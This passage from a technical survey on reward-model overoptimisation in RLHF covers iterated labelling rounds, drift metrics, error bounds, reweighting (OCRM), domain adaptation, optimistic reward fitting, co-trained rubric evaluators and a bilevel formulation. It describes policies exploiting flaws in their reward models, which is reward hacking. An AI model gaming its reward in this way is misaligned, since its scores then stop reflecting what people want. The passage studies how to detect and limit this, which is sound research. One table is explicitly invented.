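These curves describe GPT-3-era models and one set of prompts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the 2022 work varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. A team therefore cannot use the formulas to work out how much further it can train with each additional thousand labels. The experiments also treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they cannot detect any difference between the labels and what people want.

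A more practical weakness is that a judge in a live run has to rate the same unfamiliar responses as the reward model. The 32-billion-parameter judge in the story experiments agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, so the figure doesn't measure its accuracy on stories written by a policy. By its ratings, one policy trained against a fine-tuned reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy trained against the same judge without fine-tuning. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of outputs from the best checkpoints, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, too close to half to show which side was better. Both judges came from the Qwen3 family, as did the policies.

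Using several judges reduces dependence on any one of them. *EvoRS* (2026) averaged the scores of three judges on the CoSER benchmark, where Qwen3-8B scored 64.5 before training. Training with RaR, a baseline reward method, lowered the score to 62.0, while training with a reward system that changed along with the policy raised it to 66.4.

Proxy and judge scores have no common scale, so a team should standardise both on the reference policy's responses before comparing them. It should also read some of the outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking examples with unusually high reward but weak independent support. The team may notice an exploit in these examples before it affects the average scores.

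### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

The 2022 experiments covered a single round, but they were published with a prediction for several. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score should be higher by $b\,d\log k$ than if it covers $d$ in one round. Using two rounds would then give half the gain of using four. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round sum to $d$.

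Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. They used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration and varied three things between rounds:

- the reward model's training data (the latest pairs only, all pairs so far, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds);
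- the reward (the latest model, the mean or minimum of all models so far, or one model with averaged weights);
- the policy's starting point (the supervised fine-tuned model, the last policy, or a point between earlier weights).

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round when all pairs were pooled and the policy was reset to the fine-tuned model each time. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By round four, it stayed positive at that KL with all three ways of choosing data. Pooling did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

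Pooling also meant more data, up to 4,000 pairs against 1,000, and more data reduces overoptimisation even without new rounds. The version that kept only the latest 1,000 pairs is a fairer test of freshness. It also improved a great deal over round one, so recent pairs help even without more data.

Combining reward models from different rounds did not clearly help the 70-million-parameter models. With larger models, taking the mean or minimum of the rewards worked almost as well as pooling the data. The choice of starting policy for each round mattered more. Policies that started from the previous round's policy lost entropy (their outputs became less varied), and their mean gold score did not exceed zero in rounds three and four. Interpolating between earlier weights gave steady improvement on average but did not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most.

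The results broadly match the predicted diminishing returns, but they don't test the formula, because the best configuration returned to the starting model every round, so distances did not accumulate.

Wolf and colleagues also compared whole distributions of scores, since a similar mean can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. They standardised the proxy scores $r$ and gold scores $s$ to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy,

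$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(r,r') + \mathbb{E}\,k(s,s') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,s),$$

where $k$ is a similarity that is largest for equal scores and $r'$ and $s'$ are independent draws. It rose again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first. This measure ignores which response received which score, though. A proxy that ranked every response in exactly the wrong order would have an MMD of zero if the scores were spread symmetrically, so it can only supplement accuracy.

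Independent judging added substantially to the compute time even at this scale. All four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU per seed and configuration, and scoring 2,000 held-out instructions with the gold model every 300 steps took another 18 hours.

### KL divergence from the policy behind the data

The KL divergence of the current policy from the policy that generated the reward model's training pairs measures drift without labels. Computing it requires only a saved copy of the old policy. The KL penalty in training usually uses the divergence from the reference policy instead. The two divergences are the same in the first round if the reference policy generated the pairs, but they differ afterwards. Ackermann and colleagues update the penalty's reference point each time they correct the reward model, so that it remains the policy for which the correction holds. When the pairs come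 from several rounds, the current policy should be compared with a mixture of the policies that generated them.

KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, whether or not the move does any harm. The three-length policy trained on a perfect reward model is 0.90 nats from the reference and has a mean true reward of 0.99. The policy that collapsed to one sentence is only 0.51 nats away, but its reward is 0.00. In a sweep over the KL coefficient, Raychev and colleagues found that the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 as the smoothed KL grew from 0.06 to 0.89.

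KL limits don't transfer between optimisers either. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same change in gold score, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change to the policy can alter its behaviour greatly while adding little KL. In their runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an accelerating curve doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

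An average also doesn't show where the change happened. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using a related divergence at each token. More than 83% of positions had hardly changed with one training method, and more than 98% with another. If RLHF behaves similarly, which the experiment did not test, a low average could conceal large changes at a few decisive tokens. Listing the positions with the largest log-ratios would show these changes and requires no extra measurement.

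### Disagreement and diversity

A team can also train several reward models on the same labels, with different random seeds or resampled data, and measure how much their score gaps differ on new pairs. Each model requires one training run and one extra scoring pass.

Disagreement between reward models shows where the labels do not determine the score, so high disagreement is a good reason to collect more labels. In the three-length example with separate scores for each length and only 50 labelled pairs, different models would give three-sentence answers very different scores. Disagreement does not reveal an error that all the models share, so low disagreement is weak evidence that the reward model is right. With unlimited labels, every one-parameter model in that example converges to $w=0.66$, so the models do not disagree at all, yet their accuracy on the new policy's pairs is 15%.

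The share of responses with the same opening and the rate of repeated lines measure diversity from the samples alone. The share of pairs that labellers call a tie is also useful. A fall in diversity is a sign that the next batch of labels will contain few informative comparisons. In one of the story experiments, 94% of the outputs from the best checkpoint began with the same line, but the gold judge still rated them highly, since a judge that sees one pair at a time cannot detect repetition across the whole set.

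Low diversity can also be harmless. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of eight answers were all right or all wrong. These groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, however well calibrated the reward was, but a group of eight correct answers is not a failure. High surface counts can also hide a problem, because a policy may vary its wording while always making the same mistake.

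### A bound with three sources of error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a theoretical counterpart to these measurements. They bound the difference between the objective that a team measures on samples, $\hat J$, and the one it cares about, $J^\star$, which uses the true reward and the exact KL. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\ell=\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is also the policy, or mixture of policies, that supplied the reward model's data. Training code often clips $\ell$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ so that a few extreme samples do not dominate the KL estimate. For $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

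$$|\hat J - J^\star| \le \underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{C\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]}_{\text{clipping}}.$$

The sampling term contains only known quantities. With 1,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$ and 95% confidence, it equals 0.21. Using 4,000 different prompts with one response each reduces it to 0.14. Both figures hold for a policy chosen in advance. If a team picks the best of 20 checkpoints using the same samples, the term grows by about a third.

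The clipping term is $\beta$ times the average amount by which $|\ell|$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. A team can estimate this term from its existing samples, but collecting more samples does not shrink it, because clipping changes the objective itself. Lowering $\tau$ shrinks the sampling term but enlarges the clipping term. Tang and colleagues show that the best threshold clips a fraction of samples equal to twice the bracketed expression in the sampling term, or 14% in the example with 1,000 prompts. If the team also uses those samples to set $\tau$, the guarantee no longer strictly applies and the rule is a heuristic.

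Drift enters through the reward-shift term. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution it learned from, and $C$ measures how far the policy has left that distribution:

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\pi}(x,y)}{p_{\mathrm{train}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

Here $p_\pi$ and $p_{\mathrm{train}}$ are the probabilities of a prompt and response under the current policy and in the training data. $C$ is 1 if the two distributions are the same. It is 4.1 for the overoptimised three-length policy, because three-sentence answers are common in the policy's output and rare in the training data.

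Pairwise labels normally don't determine $L$, because they fix only the differences between rewards. A team with human labellers therefore cannot compute it, although it can be computed in a gold-model experiment. $C$ can in principle be computed from the two policies' probabilities, but it becomes enormous for long responses. With unchanged prompts, $C^2$ is the average of $e^{\ell}$ over the policy's samples, which is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ by Jensen's inequality, so $C$ is at least 148 at a KL of 10 nats. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward-shift error cannot exceed 1, and the bound is informative at this KL only if the reward model's root-mean-square error is below 0.007. The policies in the four-round experiment exceeded a KL of 200 nats.

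The term depends on the two things that matter, the error on old data and the distance from that data, but it is useless for detecting drift in a language model. Labelling a few hundred current pairs directly measures the combined effect of the error and the distance. The theorem also concerns a finished policy in deployment and does not describe how errors build up over rounds.

### Reading a log of three rounds

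The numbers below are invented. The team takes every measurement at the end of a round, before refitting the reward model, and labels 500 new pairs each time.

| Measurement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old held-out pairs | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 70% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreement between two labellers on new pairs | 64% | 57% | 64% |
| Wins by responses given an 80–90% chance | 84% | 82% | 58% |
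| Mean proxy reward (standard deviations above the reference policy) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Independent judge's win rate against the reference policy | 61% | 66% | 58% |
| KL from the policy behind the latest data (nats) | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Disagreement of four reward models, new pairs relative to old | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Prompts where both responses open with the same sentence | 4% | 9% | 47% |

The reward model's accuracy on new pairs falls by 7 points in round two, most likely because the policy's responses have become more alike in quality rather than because of drift. The labellers also agree with each other less, which lowers the maximum achievable accuracy from about 76% to 69%. The reward model's confident predictions are still accurate, and the policy's win rate according to the judge has gone up.

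In round three, however, the reward model is barely better than chance, and its confident predictions are often wrong. Labellers agree as often as they did in round one, so the pairs are no harder. The proxy reward rises the most in this round while the judge's win rate falls, which is the pattern of overoptimisation. A team that logged only accuracy on old pairs, KL and disagreement would have thought this was its best round.

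The repeated opening is the first thing to investigate. The four reward models may all overrate it, which would explain why they agree. The team can delete the opening from a few hundred responses and score them again. If the scores drop sharply, the team should ask labellers to compare responses with and without the opening. In nearly half of the policy's own pairs, both responses have the opening, so the team can't use those pairs to learn whether labellers prefer it.

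## Retraining and reweighting the reward model between rounds

By the end of round three, the team in the invented log knows that its policy has overoptimised the reward model, and it has 500 newly labelled pairs. It must decide which pairs to refit the reward model on, where to start the next policy, how strong to make the KL penalty and how long to train before labelling again. These choices keep reward fitting and policy training as separate steps, so they still omit the dependence between the two. They can nevertheless prevent much of the damage, and a bilevel method is worth using only if it beats them when they are well tuned.

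### How often to collect labels

Suppose each round of the three-length loop stops once the log-odds between lengths have moved a quarter of the way from the current policy to the round's optimum. The table gives the policy's mean true reward after each refit, with unlimited labels and β = 0.2. The reference policy's mean true reward is 0.36.

| Refit | Full training, newest pairs only | Full training, all pairs so far | A quarter of the way, newest pairs only |
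|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 5 | −0.77 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Near the stable point, a full round multiplies any deviation by −3.2. A round that covers only a fraction $s$ of the distance multiplies it by $1-4.2s$, so the deviation shrinks as long as $s$ is below about 0.47. That limit is specific to the example, but a shorter round always limits how far the policy can exploit an error before labellers see the result.

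A real team also has a fixed labelling budget, so running four times as many rounds leaves a quarter as many labels for each. Each additional round also helps less, as Wolf and colleagues found in their four-round experiment.

Ackermann and colleagues tested different retraining intervals, reusing the old labels at each refit. Their 1-billion-parameter policy, trained with PPO, reached a higher final gold score with 100,000 samples between refits than with 50,000 or 25,000, and did much worse with 10,000. Early in training, however, shorter intervals were ahead. The researchers suspect that short intervals lower the final score because of PPO's value network, which predicts the reward a response will earn. A new reward model makes those predictions obsolete, so they reset the network at every refit, and it stays inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 samples. Group relative policy optimisation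 (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value network, so the advantage of long intervals may not carry over to it.

### Which pairs to keep

Keeping all old pairs also stops the swings shown in the table. By the fifth refit, the newest policy supplies only a fifth of the data, so it cannot shift the reward model far in one direction. However, the pooled loop improves more slowly, needing four refits before its policy is better than the one the team started with.

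Pooling did best in the four-round experiment, which also supports keeping old pairs. A team that cannot train on all the pairs can keep a fixed-size sample from every round.

### The starting policy and the KL penalty

The policy each round starts from matters because training stops before the policy reaches its optimum. If every round reached the optimum with a fixed reference policy, the starting point would make no difference. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model each round, because a policy carried over from the previous round had already lost variety.

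Ackermann and colleagues do the opposite. They continue from the latest policy and also make it the new reference for the KL penalty. The closed form shows what this does. If $r_i$ is the reward model of round $i$ and each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $m$ rounds is

$$\pi_{m+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_m(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The policy is now trained on the sum of all the reward models. If they were identical, three rounds at $\beta=0.05$ would have the same effect as one round at about $\beta=0.017$. The KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves in each round, but no longer limits how far it moves in total.

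In the three-length example, the policy in a loop with a moving reference can stop changing only where refitting on new pairs gives $w=0$, because any other score would move the policy again. The mean true reward there is 0.50, the highest that any single-parameter reward model allows. But with full training, the loop settles there only if β is above about 0.36. At β = 0.2, each round overshoots by more than the last.

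On a summarisation task, moving the KL reference had a large effect. The gold model preferred ordinary PPO's summaries to the reference summaries 59.6% of the time. Resetting only the value network and the optimiser gave 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original, stale reward model gave 67.5%, and refitting the reward model as well gave 71.7%. So about two thirds of the improvement came without any change to the reward model. Each figure comes from a single random seed. ProRL, a 2025 reinforcement-learning method, uses the same step under the name "reference resets".

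Ackermann and colleagues also tried weakening a fixed penalty in PPO. Lowering β from their default of 0.05 to 0.03 raised the gold score, but no value they tried matched their full method, even though they had not tuned β for that method. Teams cannot reuse these values with GRPO, because the same β has a different effect there. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it as a separate term in the loss.

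### Reweighting old pairs towards the current policy

A team can weight each old pair according to how likely the current policy is to produce it, rather than discarding old pairs or counting them all equally. Ackermann and colleagues propose this method, called off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), for when new labels are too expensive.

It starts from a reward model fitted to labelled pairs from the supervised fine-tuned policy $\pi_1$. Once the policy has trained against that model for a set number of samples, the team calculates how probable each old response is under the current policy $\pi_i$ and under $\pi_1$. It then gives each pair the weight

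$$\omega(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$, but neither depends on the policy, so both cancel. Averaging the weighted loss over old pairs gives the loss that the reward model would have on pairs from the current policy:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[-\omega\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

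The team refits the reward model on this loss without collecting new labels or sampling new pairs. It then moves the KL reference, resets the value network and optimiser, and continues training.

More data does not help without the weights. In the three-length example with unlimited labels, the round-one reward model has a loss of 0.85 on pairs from the policy trained against it, compared with 0.69 for giving each answer a 50% chance of being preferred and 0.56 for the best one-parameter model. Fitting to unlimited old pairs with the weights produces that best model. A pair of two- and three-sentence answers gets a weight of 30, a pair of one- and two-sentence answers gets 0.04, and the fit returns $w=-1.59$, the same value as if labellers had compared new responses.

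In that example, the correction does not stop a reward model with $w=-1.59$ from making the policy collapse to one sentence. Even with perfect reweighting, the loop swings just as it does with fresh labels. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that OCRM removes one cause of inconsistency but does not guarantee an optimal policy.

### The price of the weights

With a finite number of pairs, a few can dominate the fit. Among 1,000 old pairs in the three-length example, only about 15 compare a two-sentence answer with a three-sentence one, and these largely determine $w$. Dividing the number of pairs by the mean squared weight gives the effective sample size, which shows that the 1,000 weighted pairs are equivalent to fewer than four unweighted ones.

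The error bound for OCRM reflects this. Let $W$ be the largest possible weight, $C_\ell$ the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ a measure of how easily the reward model family can fit noise in $n$ pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted model's loss on current pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

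Both terms vanish as $n$ grows, but if $W$ doubles, it takes four times as many pairs to keep the second term the same. For text, $W$ is extremely large. If the current policy makes every token of a 106-token response 10% more likely, the ratio for that response is about 24,000, and for a pair of such responses it is about 600 million.

Reweighting also cannot make up for missing coverage in the old pairs. If the policy has learned an exploit that the fine-tuned model would practically never write, no old pair contains it, and no weighting can show how people would judge it. The formula is still defined in this case, because language models give every possible response a probability above zero.

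Ackermann and colleagues control the variance by flattening the weights. With $p_1$ and $p_i$ for the probability of a pair under the old and current policies, they use

$$\omega' = \left(\frac{p_i}{\alpha p_1+(1-\alpha)p_i}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001.$$

Setting both α and η to 1 would restore the full correction, while η = 0 would weight every pair equally. With the values used in the language-model experiments, two pairs whose log-ratios differ by 100 nats get weights that differ by at most about 10%, and no pair can have a weight above 1.003. The reward model in these experiments is therefore very close to unweighted, so the theorem, which concerns full weights, has little bearing on them.

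### What OCRM achieved

In the experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses from each fine-tuned model, always choosing the response with the higher gold score. The figures below are the percentages of responses that the gold model preferred to the reference responses in the dataset. OCRM trained three reward models in succession.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | OCRM |
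|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.7, 2.7 and 1.7 points, and the other rows use one seed each. The gains on summaries are large, but those on chat are about three points, too small to confirm with a single seed. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, PPO scored 57.0% and OCRM 70.4%. Further refits brought smaller gains. In a single-seed run, the win rate was 71.7% with three reward models, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five.

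On eight A100 GPUs, OCRM took 653 minutes and PPO took 549, a modest increase of 19%. Each refit took 52 minutes, including ten to calculate the weights. Output diversity fell slightly, from 11.9 to 11.3 distinct meanings among 20 responses to the same prompt.

It is much less clear whether the weights themselves caused the improvement. In a test with two reward models, η = 0.001 gave 74.3%, η = 0.003 gave 70.0%, η = 0.01 gave 74.3% and η = 0.03 gave 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The results show no trend with the amount of correction, though one would expect a trend if correcting the distribution were the main benefit. There was no control that used the moving KL reference with a reward model refitted with equal weights. The policy trains on the sum of successive reward models, so part of the gain might come from averaging out errors that differ between them.

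New responses are of little use if their labels are poor. A rival method in the same experiments invented labels by sampling ten new responses to a prompt, grouping those with the same meaning, and treating a response from the largest group as better than one from a smaller group. On Pythia 1B summaries it averaged 57.1%, below plain PPO, and varied by almost 10 points between seeds.

### Adapting to unlabelled responses

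*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that uses labelled pairs from a source distribution and unlabelled responses from a target distribution. In RLHF, the source is the original preference data and the target is the current policy's output.

The reward model uses a language model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers. A reward head computes the score from this embedding and learns from the labelled pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second network, the critic, learns to give source embeddings high values and target embeddings low ones, under a limit on how steeply its output may change. The gap between the average values of the two groups estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other. As training continues, the language model adjusts its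 embeddings to reduce this gap while the critic learns to widen it. Unlike importance weighting, this method does not require old responses to resemble new ones word for word.

Wu and Choudhury justify the approach with a bound. If the reward model changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then

$$\text{error on target}\;\le\;\text{error on source}+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\text{source},\text{target}),$$

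where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. The bound needs a condition that the theorem leaves out, namely that human preferences do not reverse between nearby responses. Suppose people prefer response A to response B, but a one-word change to A introduces a false claim and makes them prefer B. The distributions with and without that change can be very close, yet a reward model that is confidently right about the first will be confidently wrong about the second.

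Matching the embeddings can also remove information that the reward model needs. In the three-length example, three-sentence answers make up 2% of the source data and 57% of the new policy's output. The network can make the two sets indistinguishable only by giving many three-sentence answers the same embeddings as shorter ones, which hides the flaw that the policy is exploiting. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar shortcut in their toy task, where the model could align fruit with vegetables and keep a rule that is wrong for the target.

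The method works well when the change of domain does not affect quality. When the labels were in English and the test pairs in Korean, Thai or Chinese, the method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. With only ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples, it raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

The test during PPO training was small, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy and 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. A larger model checked whether the policy complied or refused, and the true reward was the share of correct decisions. After each of 20 passes of PPO, the policy wrote one response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to those responses. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a frozen reward model and was higher on held-out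 prompts. Wu and Choudhury plot these results but don't give the numbers. They also halved the learning rates in the DIAL runs every five passes, but report that the same schedule did not help the baseline. However, the task has only two kinds of answer, so it gives the policy few ways to exploit a reward model.

### Making the reward model optimistic

Reweighting and adaptation focus on responses that the policy already gives. They don't correct the scores of good responses that the reward model underrates, because the policy stops producing those responses and labellers never see them. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by biasing the reward fit towards optimism.

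Reinforcement learning has long used optimism to explore. An agent treats an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows, tries it, and learns from the result. The usual way is to compute a confidence interval for each option, which no one knows how to do reliably for a large neural network. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) avoids the interval. Let $J^\star(r)$ be the highest value of the policy objective, reward minus KL penalty, that any policy can reach under reward model $r$. VPO fits

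$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\Big\{-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\alpha\,J^\star(r)\Big\}.$$

Among reward models that explain the labels about equally well, the fit favours the one under which the best achievable policy would score highest. Offline RLHF collects no new labels that could correct a mistake, so the sign of the last term is reversed to make the fit pessimistic.

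The formula needs one more condition. Adding 10 points to every score leaves the first term unchanged but raises $J^\star$ by 10, so the fit could lower its objective forever without learning anything. Mei and colleagues therefore require the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. This also makes the method practical. From the closed form, $J^\star(r)$ is the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$ over prompts, and $\beta\log Z(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ for any response $y$, where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for $r$. Averaging over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ removes the reward, leaving

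$$J^\star(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

VPO can then train the policy directly with the DPO loss plus $\alpha\beta$ times the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over calibration responses. In online use, the extra term lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy usually generates.

On the sky prompt, the reference policy gives A with probability 0.30 and B with 0.70. If it is also the calibration policy and β = 1, a one-point reward lead for A makes $J^\star$ equal to 0.116, while the same lead for B makes it 0.090, so optimism favours the rarer answer. Labels soon override this effect because the first term is a sum over pairs and grows with the data. If A wins 73% of comparisons, the ordinary fit gives it a lead of 1. With α = 1, VPO gives 1.14 after ten comparisons and 1.001 after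 a thousand. With no comparisons, the lead can grow without limit, so in practice a team needs bounded rewards or early stopping.

Optimism therefore helps when labels are scarce but does little about limited capacity. With unlimited labels in the three-length example, VPO would give the same $w$ and the same swings as the ordinary fit. VPO also deliberately overrates some responses, which is safe only if labellers soon compare them with others. Mei and colleagues prove that online VPO matches the standard rates for exploration when the reward is a linear function of known features, and they report gains on language-model tasks including summarisation.

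### Evaluators that train alongside the policy

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* instead replaces the single score with a list of yes/no criteria. The policy samples eight responses to a prompt, and a generator model uses them to write the criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen verifier model then checks every response against every criterion, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

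Before each round of policy training, the generator trains on responses from the latest policy and receives a reward for criteria that separate them. If a share $v$ of the responses meets a criterion, the reward is $v(1-v)$. With eight responses, this is 0.25 if four meet the criterion and 0.11 if seven do. If all eight do, the reward is zero, because even a sensible criterion is useless for training when every response meets it.

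Reversing every yes and no would earn the same reward for separation, so the generator needs a second objective to distinguish good responses from bad. This objective uses a dataset of prompts with seven ranked responses each. The criteria the generator writes for the policy's responses must also put those seven in roughly the right order. Across six evaluator benchmarks, average accuracy was 58.1% with both objectives, 56.9% without the ranked responses and 52.7% without the reward for separation. The method needs no new preference labels, but its measure of quality still comes from old responses by other models.

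Training with DynamicRubric raised Qwen3-8B's win rate from 38.5% to 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended instructions. Training with criteria that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompt alone gave a win rate of 58.5%. Training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave 35.2%, even though that model was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter generator on two evaluator benchmarks, JudgeBench (66.0% against 57.4%) and RM-Bench (85.2% against 69.8%). The DynamicRubric policy also ranked first with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

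These comparisons change the evaluator's design as well as its training data, so they don't show how much retraining contributes. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of retraining. After one round, one copy of the generator trained further on responses from the original policy and another on responses from the updated policy. The copy trained on the updated policy's responses improved more, while the other sometimes got worse. The updated policy then gained more on all four writing and instruction benchmarks when it trained against the refreshed generator than against the round-one generator. This is direct evidence against using a stale evaluator, though it covers only one additional round.

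The procedure took 3.0 times as many GPU hours as training without a reward model, compared with 2.4 times for training with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. But it uses less memory, because the generator, verifier and policy have the same architecture and can take turns on the same GPUs.

### Use in production

Large developers train their models in repeated rounds. Ackermann and colleagues describe Meta's Llama 3 as going through several stages of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *DynamicRubric*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, gives an example in which the evaluator is trained too. The researchers applied the method to an 80-billion-parameter model that writes answers in WeChat Search, where it now handles all traffic, tens of millions of requests a day. They also refresh the ranked responses over time so that the evaluator can follow changing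 goals.

In an online test against the previous production model, the new model produced statistically significant increases in search volume, time spent and positive user actions. Tencent withheld the figures. The result shows that the method works at scale, but it does not isolate the effect of a newer evaluator, because the two models also differed in other ways. People may also have searched more and spent more time because they did not find what they wanted at the first attempt.

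## Treating reward learning and policy optimisation as one bilevel problem

PARL changes the objective to include the reward model's effect on its own future data, whereas fresh labels, reweighted pairs and evaluators that train alongside the policy all give the reward model more relevant data. Chakraborty and colleagues released PARL as a preprint in August 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2024. To their knowledge, it was the first formulation of RLHF as a bilevel problem.

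### The reward model as leader

In PARL, the reward model is the leader and the policy is the follower. Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters and $\theta$ the policy's. Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of labelled pairs when $\pi_\theta$ generates both responses, and $\ell_\phi$ for the Bradley–Terry loss on one pair. The two levels are

$$\text{upper:}\quad \min_\phi\; F(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta^*(\phi))}\big[\ell_\phi(x,y_w,y_l)\big],$$

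$$\text{lower:}\quad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta V(\phi,\theta).$$

Here $V(\phi,\theta)$ is the policy's objective under the reward model $r_\phi$. For the robots in the PARL experiments, it is the total discounted reward over a run. For a language model, it would be the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

The reward parameters $\phi$ affect the upper-level objective through both the scores inside $\ell_\phi$ and the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta^*(\phi))$. PARL accounts for both effects, whereas ordinary refitting treats the distribution as fixed. PARL therefore targets the performative optimum rather than a stable point.

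Chakraborty and colleagues also apply the framework on paper to two problems outside preference learning. In one, a planner sets tax rates while households adjust their work and spending. In the other, a designer places a workbench so that a robot arm uses less energy. In both, the leader's objective measures the outcome itself (social welfare or energy), whereas in RLHF it measures how well the reward model predicts labels on pairs the policy generates.

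### Deriving the hypergradient

Training the reward model as a leader requires the hypergradient, which is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\phi$, including the effect of $\phi$ through the policy.

The first step is to write both effects of a change in $\phi$, on the scores and on the pairs, as averages over pairs that the policy can generate. This is possible because the derivative of a pair's probability $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$:

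$$\frac{dF}{d\phi}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\,\ell_\phi\big]}_{\text{ordinary refitting}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\phi\,\nabla_\phi\log p(x,y_w,y_l;\theta^*(\phi))\big]}_{\text{the pairs change}}.$$

The second step uses the chain rule. As in the OCRM weights, only the two response probabilities in $p$ depend on the policy, and $\phi$ affects them only through $\theta^*(\phi)$. The second term is therefore

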